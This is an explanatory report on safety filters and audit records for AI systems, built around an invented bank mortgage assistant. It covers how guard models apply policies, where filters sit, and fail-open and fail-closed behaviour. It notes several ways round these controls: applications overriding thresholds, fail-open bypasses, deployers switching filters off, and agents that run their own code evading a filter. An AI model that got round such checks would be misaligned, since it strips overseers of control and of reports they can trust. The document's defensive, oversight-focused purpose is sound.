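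The `short_reply_type` field sets how the application responds. The schema has seven standard values: an explicit refusal, an informative answer, an informative answer with a disclaimer, a polite redirect to another topic, a partial answer, `ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN` and `SILENT_LOG`. Escalation hands the conversation to a member of staff, which works only if one is available. With `SILENT_LOG`, the assistant answers normally and the system logs the exchange for later review. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a risk comes up, but it cannot protect the customer, because the review happens after the reply is sent.

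The idea behind the `exception` field comes from programming, where a program that meets a condition it cannot handle raises a named exception for another part of the program to deal with. MORTGAGE_ADVICE_EXCEPTION could likewise pass from the filter to the assistant, to another AI system or to an incident queue, always under the same name. The bank could also count these exceptions, but the count might be ambiguous. Baracaldo and colleagues define an exception as something a policy violation triggers, yet one of their examples is triggered when a user merely asks for information about underage drinking. Two hundred exceptions in March might therefore mean that 200 customers asked for advice or that the assistant drafted 200 replies giving it, which is much worse. The bank would do better to use one name for requests and another for drafted replies.

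The reply type and the exception determine what happens after a verdict, but the lawyers and engineers who tried out the schema for IBM largely ignored both fields. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can add them later. But a developer who changes ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN to SILENT_LOG changes the bank's policy, and that change needs the same approval as a change to the policy's wording.

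*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI in clinical coordination, proposes a shared registry from which smaller health institutions could adopt existing policies rather than write every rule from scratch. An organisation that borrows a rule must still decide whether it fits local conditions. For example, IBM's sample policies for a tourism assistant include two on alcohol. The assistant refuses requests about minors obtaining beer where adults may legally drink, though it may state the legal drinking age. It steers every alcohol question towards non-alcoholic alternatives where alcohol is prohibited. IBM also supplies a tool that compares policies and reports a high-severity conflict when one allows what another forbids, but experts still have to check its output.

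### From a written rule to a yes or no

A guard model cannot use the policy file as it stands. IBM Research's documentation for the current model, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, describes a block of instructions with three parts. The first sets whether the model reasons before answering, the second states the criterion in free text, and the third is a fixed instruction to answer "yes" if the assistant's last message meets the criterion and "no" otherwise. The software adds this block to the end of the conversation.

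IBM's policy tools convert the file into a criterion, which for the bank might read: "The assistant's reply recommends that the customer shorten, extend or keep a mortgage term, or claims that the customer can afford a given payment. Figures, published charges and an offer to speak to an adviser do not count."

This criterion describes a violation, so "yes" means the reply breaks the rule. The documentation also includes criteria that describe the desired result, such as each line of a poem starting with a capital letter, where "no" means failure. If an engineer writes the bank's rule as "the reply contains no financial advice" without changing anything else, the software will block the good replies and send out the bad ones.

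Under the converted criterion, the guard model returns only "yes" or "no", without a reply type, exception name or policy version. Ordinary software has to look these up and attach them, so a correct verdict can still lead to the wrong action if that step fails.

Version 4.1 applies custom criteria much better than version 3.3 did. IBM Research measures this with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on texts that meet a criterion and its accuracy on texts that do not. Guessing would score 0.5. The score rose from 0.458 to 0.844 on a test with several formatting rules per prompt, and from 0.535 to 0.706 on a broader set of human-annotated instructions. The tests cover such things as whether the last word of a reply is "complaint" or whether a list of places is confined to the United States, which is a different kind of task from deciding whether a remark amounts to financial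 advice. IBM Research warns that custom criteria need testing and that it trained and tested the model only on English. Baracaldo and colleagues evaluated how usable their schema is and how good the data it generates is, but not how accurately the guard model applies a converted policy.

The same policy file can produce training and test material. IBM's pipeline has a language model write questions designed to make an assistant break the rule, then removes near-duplicates. It keeps only the questions that Granite Guardian classifies as unsafe, generates a compliant answer to each, and keeps only the answers that Granite Guardian classifies as safe. This is a sensible way to train an assistant, but testing Granite Guardian on the remaining questions would overstate its recall, because the pipeline has already discarded every unsafe question that it misclassifies as safe.

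### Where to attach the filter

An organisation can run a filter inside the application, at the model provider, or at a shared gateway, which is a program that passes requests from all the organisation's applications to language models.

| Place | Information available to the filter | What it can enforce | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Whatever the application holds, including account data and tool results | Any action, including a handover to staff | The application's developers |
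| Shared gateway | Messages, tool calls and the identity of the calling team | Blocking or rewriting, for every application that uses the gateway | The gateway's administrators |
| Model provider | Prompts and replies from all its customers | Refusing, blocking or suspending an account | The provider, and customers where it gives them settings |

Filters inside the application have the most information but are the least independent of it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls such checks self-regulation, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them separately from the system they check. This objection is fair when the system is an AI agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, because an agent that can write and run code could write code that bypasses its own filter. The objection goes too far for ordinary software,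 since an auditor can read the application's code and logs.

A gateway separates the filter from the application. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the documentation for one gateway, lists what a filter receives: the text and images of each request, the available tools, any tool calls, identifiers for the user and team, and a trace identifier that links calls from the same conversation. When the filter checks a reply, however, it receives neither the tool definitions nor the structured conversation. A guard model that compares a tool call with the tool's definition would therefore have to keep the definition from the earlier request and match the request to the reply by their shared call identifier.

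The filter can return one of three answers to the gateway: block the text, pass it, or pass it with changes. Not all of IBM's seven reply types match one of these. A polite redirect could be a changed text, and SILENT_LOG could be a pass that the filter records on its own side. ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN has no counterpart, so the filter would have to block the reply and give a reason, and the bank's application would have to recognise that reason and call a member of staff. If nobody has programmed the application to do this, the customer gets an error message instead of an adviser.

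An application may also be able to skip a gateway filter or change its settings. LiteLLM lets an administrator turn a filter on by default, but in its basic example the application requests the filter by name. In another example, the application sends its own threshold, 0.9, with the request. If the bank's filter accepts such values, an application can override an approved threshold of 0.8.

The same gateway has an approval step for new filters. According to LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*, a developer registers a filter, which has the status "pending_review" until an administrator approves or rejects it. The administrator can see who submitted it, when, and the web address where it runs. The team that owns the filter can update it freely, and the procedure has no step for approving later changes at that address. An approval may therefore refer to a guard model and a policy that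 the team has since replaced.

Gateways can also chain filters. In an example from LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, a fast filter checks everything and a stricter one checks only what the fast one flagged. The stricter filter can clear false alarms, but it never receives the violations the fast one missed. If the fast filter catches 900 of 1,000 violations and the stricter one confirms 95% of those, the chain catches 855. Reporting only the stricter filter's accuracy would therefore mislead an auditor.

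Providers also offer filters, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a different design at each of the four providers it examined. Amazon sells a configurable filtering layer. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and notifies the calling software when it has stopped a reply. OpenAI has a free moderation service that the customer's application must call separately. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm but not adjust other filters, including one for child sexual abuse material. A filter that the bank cannot switch off is strong protection against the bank's own mistakes. But the provider writes the policy behind it, which is unlikely to cover mortgage advice, so a bank that filters in all three places is applying two policies of its own and one written by its provider.

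### When the filter itself fails

When a filter crashes, times out or loses its connection, a system that fails closed blocks the request, and one that fails open lets it through unchecked.

Suppose the bank's guard model is down for two hours. At a million requests a month, about 2,800 requests arrive during the outage, and at the invented rate of one violation per thousand, about three of them break the policy. Failing closed would block all 2,800 requests to stop those three, which seems excessive for an ordinary outage. The case for failing closed is stronger if a very long message can make the filter time out, because an attacker can then choose when the filter fails. It is also stronger if the assistant can move money.

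Kaptein and colleagues regard failing closed as the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. LiteLLM's gateway fails closed by default. An administrator can set it to fail open either when the gateway cannot reach the filter or on any error, and LiteLLM labels the second option "a complete bypass on failure". The gateway logs each bypass at its highest severity level, with call and trace identifiers, so an auditor can count them. It can also retry a check that timed out up to five times, so with a five-second limit per attempt, a customer might wait thirty seconds for a verdict.

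A single product can have conflicting defaults. Fiddler, a monitoring company, offers a filter for LiteLLM's gateway that by default fails closed if the gateway cannot reach it, but fails open if one of its internal checks does not finish. Each case has its own setting. When a check does not finish, the gateway presumably receives a normal answer, so its own log would not record the bypass. A bank has to check both settings before telling a regulator that its filter fails closed.

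### Trial runs and staged rollout

A new rule can block too much, so organisations often run it first without enforcing it. In Databricks' dry-run mode, the gateway evaluates each request or reply and records the result but takes no action. Several of the compatible filters in LiteLLM's catalogue have a monitor-only mode. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting every new policy this way and checking the results against a representative sample of real activity before enforcing it.

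The bank could run its advice rule for two weeks without blocking any replies, have reviewers read what it flagged, and estimate how many customers it would have blocked wrongly. The trial cannot show how people react to being blocked. Some will rephrase the question, and a few will keep trying until something gets through. The log will also be misleading unless each entry records whether the rule was on trial or being enforced. An entry that reads "violation, block" suggests that the reply was blocked, but during a trial the customer received it.

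Enforcement can then be introduced in stages. Ansari describes a release sequence in which a new version is validated, tested in an isolated environment, and run in shadow mode, alongside the live system but with no effect on it. The new version then goes through an approval gate and can be rolled back if necessary. *ClinGuard* applies the idea to purchasing. Hospitals would judge a supplier's agent by its performance in shadow mode on an "autonomy ladder", the policies it must satisfy, and the audit traces it produces, instead of relying on the supplier's claims. For a filter, the approver should see the trial's false positive rate, and the bank should keep the old guard model so that it can switch back.

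### Rules that depend on the whole path

The verdicts described so far each cover one message, one reply or one tool call, which is not enough for agents. An agent that processes mortgage applications may need to read income records and send emails to people outside the bank. Each action is harmless by itself, but an email to an outside broker straight after the agent has read an income record may be a leak. A filter that checks only the email's text can catch an account number, but it has no information about what the agent read before.

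Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent's whole path:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the list of steps it has completed, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that s* would violate the policy. Access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt don't fit this function, because they make bad actions less likely without evaluating any of them.

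One of the example policies addresses leaks. Every data source has a sensitivity level, and the software records the highest level the agent has accessed. If the agent then tries to send something outside, the score is that level divided by the maximum level. An agent that has read an income record at level 4 of 5 gets 0.8 for any outside email, while one that has read only public interest rates gets close to zero. The shared record Σ is used for information barriers, such as the one between takeover advisers and traders, where no single agent's path contains the violation.

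The software, which Kaptein and colleagues call a policy engine, combines the scores of all policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the leak policy gives a score of 0.8 and another gives 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82. The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers", which can mean adding a hint to the agent's instructions or pausing for human approval. Ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so an organisation can block useful work by adding rules that look harmless individually. The formula also gives a true probability only if the violations are independent, and violations of rules about the same email rarely are. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores measure severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

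They require the policy function to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can recompute any decision. Because a guard model's verdict may vary, the call to the model becomes a step in the path, and a fixed rule acts on the verdict it returned. An auditor can then check that the bank followed its own rule without reproducing the verdict.

Human approval is also a step in the path. One example policy blocks a high-risk agent's outside actions unless an approval already appears in the path. Taken literally, this is too weak, because an approval at step 3 for one email would also allow a different email at step 40. The bank would need to tie each approval to a particular action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a hurried reviewer given a long block of text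 may approve anything.

These rules bind an agent only if it cannot act without passing through the engine. An agent that calls the engine voluntarily can skip the call, and one that can run its own code may find a way around even a compulsory check. The paper describes a working product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, but it presents no experiments, so the design's effect on violations is unknown.

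### How much of this already exists

Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcement, including output filters, permissions for agents' actions and emergency shutdown. Ansari rates fifteen of them "currently deployable". Two more need integration work, two need further research, and one is speculative.

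A mechanism is rated deployable if at least one major provider has its technical foundation in production. This is similar to the evidence a published design gives, but stronger, because it shows that engineers can build the mechanism and customers can buy it. It does not show that a bank with the mechanism sends out fewer harmful replies than a bank without it, which neither Ansari, Baracaldo and colleagues nor Kaptein and colleagues measured. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

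Most of the fifteen also depend on the operator to apply its declared filters and report honestly. To test this, Ansari rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that deploys it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Output filtering was rated adequate against only two of the twelve, the least capable users and the least capable deployers. A more capable deployer can self-host the model and switch the filter off. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none of the twenty mechanisms was rated adequate, and seventeen were rated inadequate.

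Few banks have a state's resources, but the assumption still matters for an audit because the deployer is the company being audited. An auditor who accepts that the filter ran as declared has assumed what the audit is supposed to establish. Ansari rates the cryptographic signing of tool calls higher. Two providers already offer it, and it was not inadequate against any of the twelve. Although a bank can switch off its own filter, it would need the provider's key to forge the provider's signature.

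## What an audit record should contain

In June, a customer complains that her bank's mortgage assistant talked her into a fifteen-year term on 12 March. The employee investigating needs to know which versions of the assistant and its filter were live that morning, which rule applied to the reply, what the filter decided, what then happened to the reply, and who had authorised all this. The bank has to decide in advance what to record, because it usually can't recover unrecorded details months later.

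### From the first training run to the incident report

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) starts from almost the same case. A bank trains a bought-in model further on its customer-service transcripts, connects it to the product catalogue, adds guardrails (another name for safety filters) and releases it to some of its customers. Months later, the bank's underwriters tell a customer who followed the model's guidance that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income. Investigators have to piece the history together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The scenario is invented, so it does not show how common the problem is.

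One proposed remedy is a single chronological audit trail covering all five stages of the model's life. The trail records a manager's approval in the same way as any other entry.

| Stage | What the trail should hold |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the training data, filtering steps, training settings, the decision to release |
| Choice of a base model | Exact version and origin, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, the responsible owner |
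| Adaptation and evaluation | Versions of training data, prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies; test results and known limitations; who judged the system ready |
| Deployment | When and where each version went live, its settings and filters, which customers could use it, who could change it or roll it back |
| Operation | Usage, recurring checks, abnormal filter activity, complaints, incidents and repairs |

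A bank that buys its model has nothing to enter in the first row. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider publish a signed reference to an entry in its own audit trail, with a few harmless details such as version numbers. If the provider agrees to take part, the bank's auditor could then check the link without access to the provider's data.

The design has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters send an event whenever something relevant happens, such as a training run ending, a setting changing or a filter firing (`GuardrailTriggered`). People add their own entries through three other types of event. An `Approval` authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An `Attestation` formally states something, such as that an evaluation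 is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, the reasons, what it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents. For example, if the guard model were not ready for a launch, a waiver might let the assistant run on keyword rules for two weeks, and an auditor could later check whether that limit was kept.

The store layer keeps events in a file or database that accepts only additions, with a hash chain to expose later changes. The use layer is software that lets an auditor check the chain, list everything that happened to one deployment, compare two approved versions or export a bundle of evidence.

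In the schema Ojewale and colleagues propose, all events have the same core fields. These record the event's unique number, time and type, the system it came from, and the person or program that acted. Separate identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment let an auditor find the history of one model or deployment among millions of entries. Two hashes link the event into the chain, and a digital signature is optional. Information specific to one kind of event, including anything recorded about a filter, goes into a field called `details`. The core schema doesn't specify what `details` must contain, so two banks could both follow the schema and log very different facts about their filters. An industry can set stricter rules in a profile, such as requiring an `Approval` before any `DeploymentCompleted` event, but the paper offers no profile for safety filters.

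Ojewale and colleagues also wrote an open-source Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, to show that the design is practical. A few extra lines in a training script make it record the start and end of training, each evaluation and each saved version of the model. Another component attaches to the web service and records each request's path, its delay, and hashes of the request and response. Compliance staff enter approvals and waivers by answering prompts on a command line, without touching the application's code. All entries go into one text file, and a function called `verify_log` recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

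The library is a proof of concept. None of the ready-made emitters in the paper covers a safety filter, so the bank would have to record its filter events with the library's general-purpose logger. Ojewale and colleagues expect little overhead but report no measurements. They leave it to future research to find out how auditors and regulators use such trails, and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

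An audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. Suppose a bank's trail records a new prompt template, the standing text that the software wraps around each customer's question, on 10 March and a disputed reply from the bank's assistant on 12 March. The new template may have made the assistant pushier, or the assistant might have written the same reply under the old one. The trail identifies the two versions to compare, but to find out whether the change mattered, engineers would have to put the question to both many times and compare the answers.

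### What a filter event has to add

The name `GuardrailTriggered` suggests an event that is recorded when a filter fires. If the bank records nothing else about its filter, an auditor cannot distinguish a reply that the filter passed from one that it never checked, because both leave only a request and a response. The auditor then cannot discover that the output check was off for half of March, or sample replies that passed the check to look for missed violations. The bank therefore needs to record an event for every check, whatever the verdict. Storage is no obstacle, since a million requests a month would take up about four gigabytes at two checks per request and two kilobytes per event.

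Each event record should identify the guard model by a fingerprint of its weights, since a name like "guard-latest" refers to a different model after every update. The record should also include the version of the policy and, separately, the version of the criterion that engineers derived from it, because they can reword the criterion while the policy stays the same. It should include the assistant's prompt template too, because a change to the template can raise the number of violations even when nobody has changed the filter.

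An audit record has to contain both the score and the threshold. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a fraud-detection model scores at 0.72, just below the review threshold of 0.75. The payment goes through and later proves fraudulent. Investigators then need to know whether the model scored the payment badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, and a log entry that reads only "allow" doesn't help them find out. If the bank also stores the scores of passed items, it can calculate how many replies a threshold of 0.7 would have held back in March without running the guard model again.

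The payment example comes from a discussion of the Decision Event Schema. The schema lists six groups of facts that Solozobov wants recorded for every automated decision: context, logic, boundary with other systems, quality indicators, any human override, and timing. Solozobov argues that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was appropriate. An auditor might rerun the March check, get 0.75 again and still not know whether anyone had tested the guard model on mortgage questions. Solozobov developed the schema for fraud detection and compliance systems and has assessed its fit elsewhere only by analysis, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a proven minimum.

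The record of a filter event should also include the category of the suspected violation, the action the software took, and whether the rule was in force or only on trial. It should include how long the check took, because a jump from 200 milliseconds to five seconds often precedes a run of timeouts. Timeouts and crashes need their own values. If the system lets replies through when the guard model fails to respond, and logs them as "allow", auditors can't distinguish them from replies that passed the check.

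Reviewers usually decide minutes or days after the check, so each decision needs its own event with the same trace identifier as the original. The event should record the decision, the reason and the times at which the reviewer opened and closed the case. Solozobov concedes that, for human overrides in general, such data alone cannot show whether the judgement was substantive or ceremonial. The times can still give grounds for suspicion, since a reviewer who approves a long conversation four seconds after opening it has probably not read it.

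### What tracing software records today

Few banks will build all of this from scratch, because tracing software already records much of what happens to a request. OpenTelemetry, an open project, sets common names for this data so one company's tools can read another's traces. Its basic unit is the span, which records a single step with its start, end and named attributes.

OpenTelemetry has not settled its names for recording generative AI activity. A notice on its website, *Moved*, refers readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the repository still marked the names as "Development" and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's list of the moved names, *Gen AI*, contains no guardrail attribute. Its nine standard operations include chatting, retrieving documents and executing a tool, but not checking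 content.

The guardrail span is therefore still a draft, and it isn't the only proposal. In May, the contributor eeee2345 (2026) proposed a separate set of five attributes for threats detected while an agent runs: the rule, the ruleset, the severity, the action and an identifier for matching related events. A bank that uses any of these names in its audit reports will probably have to change them later.

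The closest match on the existing list is a set of evaluation fields for a name, score, label and explanation. The bank could store its score of 0.75 there. But OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so the number can't be interpreted without documentation of the scale.

Microsoft already ships a version of the guardrail span in its own OpenTelemetry package. Only two of its fifteen fields are compulsory, the type of content checked and the decision, so an entry containing just "llm_input" and "allow" is valid. The optional fields are much more useful, and include the versions of the filter and the policy, a code and a reason for the decision, a hash of the input, and whether the filter changed the content. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* defines separate entries, called findings, for risk scores. Each finding has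 a risk category and a severity, and optionally a score and the policy that triggered it. A single check can produce several findings, for example one for financial advice and one for disclosing personal data.

According to Microsoft, each guardrail span should be nested under the step it protects, such as a model call or a tool call, and each filter in a chain can have its own span. Developers can add the decision after the span has started, which works for slow checks but doesn't work well for a reviewer who decides the next morning, after the span has closed.

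NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding filters to applications, uses a different layout. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes one span for the request, one for each check that runs (a "rail" in NVIDIA's terms), one for each action within the check, and one for each language model call. Because the spans are nested, an auditor can separate the guard model's calls from the main model's. The toolkit's two engines, the default LLMRails and an early release called IORails, differ in ways that matter for evidence.

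IORails sets an attribute called `rail.stop` to "true" when a check blocks a request and leaves it empty when the request passes. A check that crashes presumably leaves it empty too, though its span then has an error status. An analyst who counts every empty `rail.stop` as a pass would therefore include the crashes. Mend, a security company with its own tracing component for guardrails, classifies a block as a successful check and only a crash of the guardrail itself as an error.

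NeMo's privacy settings also affect what the audit record contains. IORails records the reason for a block only if the operator turns on content capture, which is off by default because it also stores the messages. A bank that leaves it off can see that a check blocked the reply, but not why. LLMRails can record an action's simple parameters, so an engineer could pass in the threshold and policy version to include them in the trace. A customer's name passed in as a parameter could also be recorded, even with content capture off, because NVIDIA ties that setting only to prompts, replies and similar text.

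A trace can also be missing altogether. With IORails, the application has to turn on tracing in NeMo and set up OpenTelemetry's recording component. Otherwise, the software silently discards every span. LLMRails builds its spans only after a request has finished, so a server that fails partway through might leave none. The bank should send a test request after each release and check that its spans arrive.

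| Fact | OpenTelemetry's moved names | Microsoft's guardrail span and findings | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Model name | Name, provider and version | Model name |
| Policy version | No field | Optional | No field |
| Score | General evaluation score | Optional, in each finding | No field |
| Threshold | No field | No field | No field; possible as a parameter in LLMRails |
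| Decision | General evaluation label | Required | Mark on a block; LLMRails can list other decisions |
| Reason | General evaluation explanation | Optional | IORails: on a block, with content capture on |
| Human review | No field | No field | No field |
| Approval of the rule | No field | No field | No field |

The last two rows are empty, which is unsurprising because engineers designed tracing to find software faults. The bank has to add the missing facts itself, and the `Approval` event is a sensible model.

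### Tool calls and borrowed authority

If an assistant can change an address or make a payment, the audit record also needs to show the tool it used, the arguments sent to the tool, the result, and the person on whose authority it acted. OpenTelemetry defines names for the first three but not for the last.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes fields to fill this gap. The record of each tool call would contain the task a human approved, the permission in force with its scope and expiry, the inputs and outputs, and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. It would also contain the policy decision, including the rule that matched and any approval, and links to the information that led to the call.

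Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent passes the job to a booking agent, which charges $847 to the user's card under a limit of $1,500. An ordinary log would show a payment made with the booking agent's valid credentials. For the user to trace the charge, the record must also show that the booking agent acted for the first agent, that the first agent acted for the user, and that the user's task set the limits. They call the absence of such a chain the attribution gap, and regard it as more dangerous than a call with no valid credentials because every formal check passes and nothing looks wrong.

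Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They qualify the figure with "if representative", and Strata has an interest in a low figure because it sells identity software.

Digital signatures can strengthen the chain, but they prove only that the holder of a key delegated some authority, not that the user wanted what the agent did, such as booking a flight with two stopovers and an overnight wait. According to Surapani and colleagues, more cryptography cannot solve this problem. For important actions, the agent has to ask the user again, or engineers have to prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction.

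Records are hardest to assemble when the agents belong to different companies, because each company can verify only its own part of the chain and there may be no common log. Solozobov reaches a similar conclusion using the Decision Event Schema, and rates none of its six groups as fully recordable for systems of cooperating agents, compared with five of six for systems built from fixed rules. The ratings are one author's analysis of their own schema, but they rest on a sound reason. When several agents each make part of a decision, there may be no single moment at which software could record all of it.

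### One complete record

Janssen argues that the bank's bare log line for 12 March did not show whether the customer had read the reply before the reviewer approved it. The record below is a fuller, invented version of the same case. The draft reply gave the correct figures for a fifteen-year term and then added, "Most people in your position choose fifteen years."

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
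| Which reply was it? | `trace_id` | t-4417 |
| | `event_id` | e-90215 |
| | `checked_at` | 2026-03-12T10:00:02Z |
| What was live? | `deployment_id` | mortgage-prod-14 |
| | `main_model` | main-7.2 |
| | `prompt_template` | mortgage-22 |
| | `guard_model` | guard-8b, weights fingerprint 9c41… |
| Which rule applied? | `policy_rule` | 3.1, mortgage_term_advice |
| | `policy_commit` | 4e1c9a |
| | `guard_criterion` | term-advice-6 |
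| | `thresholds_used` | review from 0.5, block above 0.9 |
| | `mode` | enforced |
| What did the filter decide? | `stage` | output |
| | `category` | unsuitable_financial_advice |
| | `label` | yes (violation) |
| | `score` | 0.75 |
| | `latency_ms` | 212 |
| | `error` | none |
| What happened next? | `action` | hold for review |
| | `reviewer` | staff-118 |
| | `review_opened_at` | 2026-03-12T10:01:40Z |
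| | `review_closed_at` | 2026-03-12T10:04:05Z |
| | `review_decision` | allow; general statement, not a recommendation |
| | `reply_sent_at` | 2026-03-12T10:04:06Z |
| Who had authorised it? | `policy_approval` | ap-287, head of compliance, 20 February |
| | `threshold_approval` | ap-311, head of digital channels, 2 March |
| | `deployment_approval` | ap-315, model risk committee, 6 March |
| What was the text? | `text_ref` | restricted store, item 90215 |
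| | `text_digest` | keyed hash 71be… |

The `reply_sent_at` field resolves Janssen's ambiguity. The software sent the reply one second after the reviewer closed the case, so the reviewer could have stopped it. Engineers need to take this time from the program that delivers replies, because the filter may have no information about delivery.

`policy_commit` is git's identifier for one exact state of the policy. Unlike `policy_version` in IBM's schema, it changes with every rewrite of the rule. `guard_criterion` identifies the wording the guard model received. If the rule forbids recommendations but the criterion mentions only claims about affordability, an auditor can find the mistake by comparing the two.

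The record must contain the thresholds the software used for this check, not a copy of the approved settings, because some gateways let an application send its own threshold with a request. If that had happened here, `thresholds_used` would differ from the values in approval ap-311, and a simple query over the month's events would find every such case. The `error` field contains "none" because a blank could mean either that the check ran properly or that nobody programmed the field.

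With this record, the investigator can establish that the filter did what the bank had approved. It flagged the reply, the software held it, and a member of staff released it after two and a half minutes. A lower threshold for review would have changed nothing, because the reply had already crossed the existing one. A blocking threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the reply, along with any harmless ones that scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The bank still has to decide whether the reviewer misread the rule or the rule is unclear about remarks on what other customers do, and to ask the customer whether that sentence influenced her choice.

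The bank would do better to have each check record the versions it actually used, even though several of these values are the same for every check in a week. Storing them once in a deployment event, and keeping only `deployment_id` in each filter event, would save space, but four gigabytes a month costs very little, and one mistake would then affect every event that refers to the deployment. For example, if a server started using a new policy an hour before anyone recorded the change, thousands of checks would appear under the old one.

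### Keeping the text without exposing it

The last two fields in the table reflect a conflict between replaying checks and protecting customers' privacy. To replay a check, an auditor needs the exact text the guard model received, including the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents. Even then, the verdict may differ from one run to the next. But OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and NVIDIA and Mend leave messages out of traces by default.

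The bank could store a hash of the reply instead of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text. If the customer produces a copy of the reply, the bank can hash the copy and check whether the two hashes match. However, one extra space in the copy makes the match fail, and the bank has no text to replay.

A hash is also weaker protection than it seems, because anyone can guess a text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Someone who suspects that a customer asked "What would my payment be over 15 years?" needs only forty attempts to cover every term from one year to forty. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possibilities, which an ordinary graphics card can try in less than a second. The record above therefore uses a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that only people with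 the key can test a guess.

Redaction keeps the text but replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. A reviewer can often still tell whether a reply gave advice. Redaction fails when the filter is meant to detect those details, because a reply flagged for revealing an account number will look harmless once the number is gone. A guard model may also score a redacted message differently from the original. Truncating long messages, which OpenTelemetry permits, can remove the evidence too, since an attacker can put the harmful instruction at the end.

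Ojewale and colleagues recommend splitting the record. The main trail holds hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs kept under stricter access controls. Most audit questions concern versions, scores and approvals, so most auditors would never need to open the fuller logs. The split also makes deletion easier, because the bank can erase a conversation when its retention period ends and leave the main trail intact. Erasing text from inside a hash-chained entry would look like tampering. Their prototype does not include the fuller logs, and they leave access controls and encryption to whoever deploys the system.

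For the restricted store, Surapani and colleagues list several protections, including encrypting selected fields and limiting access to a stated purpose. The bank could encrypt each conversation with a separate key and keep the keys away from the engineers who run the filter. An investigator would then request item 90215 and give the complaint number as the reason, without gaining access to the other conversations from that morning. They also list differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can infer one person's data from them. It suits published monthly totals but cannot help with a single complaint.

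The bank can also store less text. Solozobov's schema has three levels of detail: lightweight, sampled and full. The bank might keep lightweight entries for most checks and full entries, with text, for everything the filter flagged and a random 1% of what it passed. At the error rates assumed for the invented bank, that 1% would be about 9,900 requests, including one missed violation on average. The bank would hold far fewer private conversations but have very little evidence about what its filter misses.

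Anyone who opens the restricted store should leave an entry with their name, the time, the item and the reason. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging access to exported evidence in the same way, and they warn that audit logs should not become a pretext for watching workers or users. In the record above, the times at which staff-118 opened and closed the case help an auditor judge whether the review was real, but a manager could also use them to rank reviewers by speed. Reviewers who know that will hurry, so the bank should restrict access to those fields too.

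## How to show that a record is unaltered and complete

The bank's full record of the disputed reply on 12 March shows that the filter worked and that a reviewer released the reply. But the bank wrote and stored that record itself, and produced it in its own defence. A sceptical auditor will want to know whether anyone has changed or removed a log entry, whether the software ever failed to write one, and whether each entry was true when written. Cryptography can expose changes and, with help from outside the bank, removals. The auditor needs other checks to detect whether the software failed to write an entry or wrote a false one.

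### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain gives every entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

SHA-256 is impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Each entry is a guard model's score out of 100. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the score and keeping the last three digits gives the next fingerprint. The starting value is 500.

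| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 500 × 7 + 31 = 3,531 | 531 |
| 2 | 75 | 531 × 7 + 75 = 3,792 | 792 |
| 3 | 12 | 792 × 7 + 12 = 5,556 | 556 |

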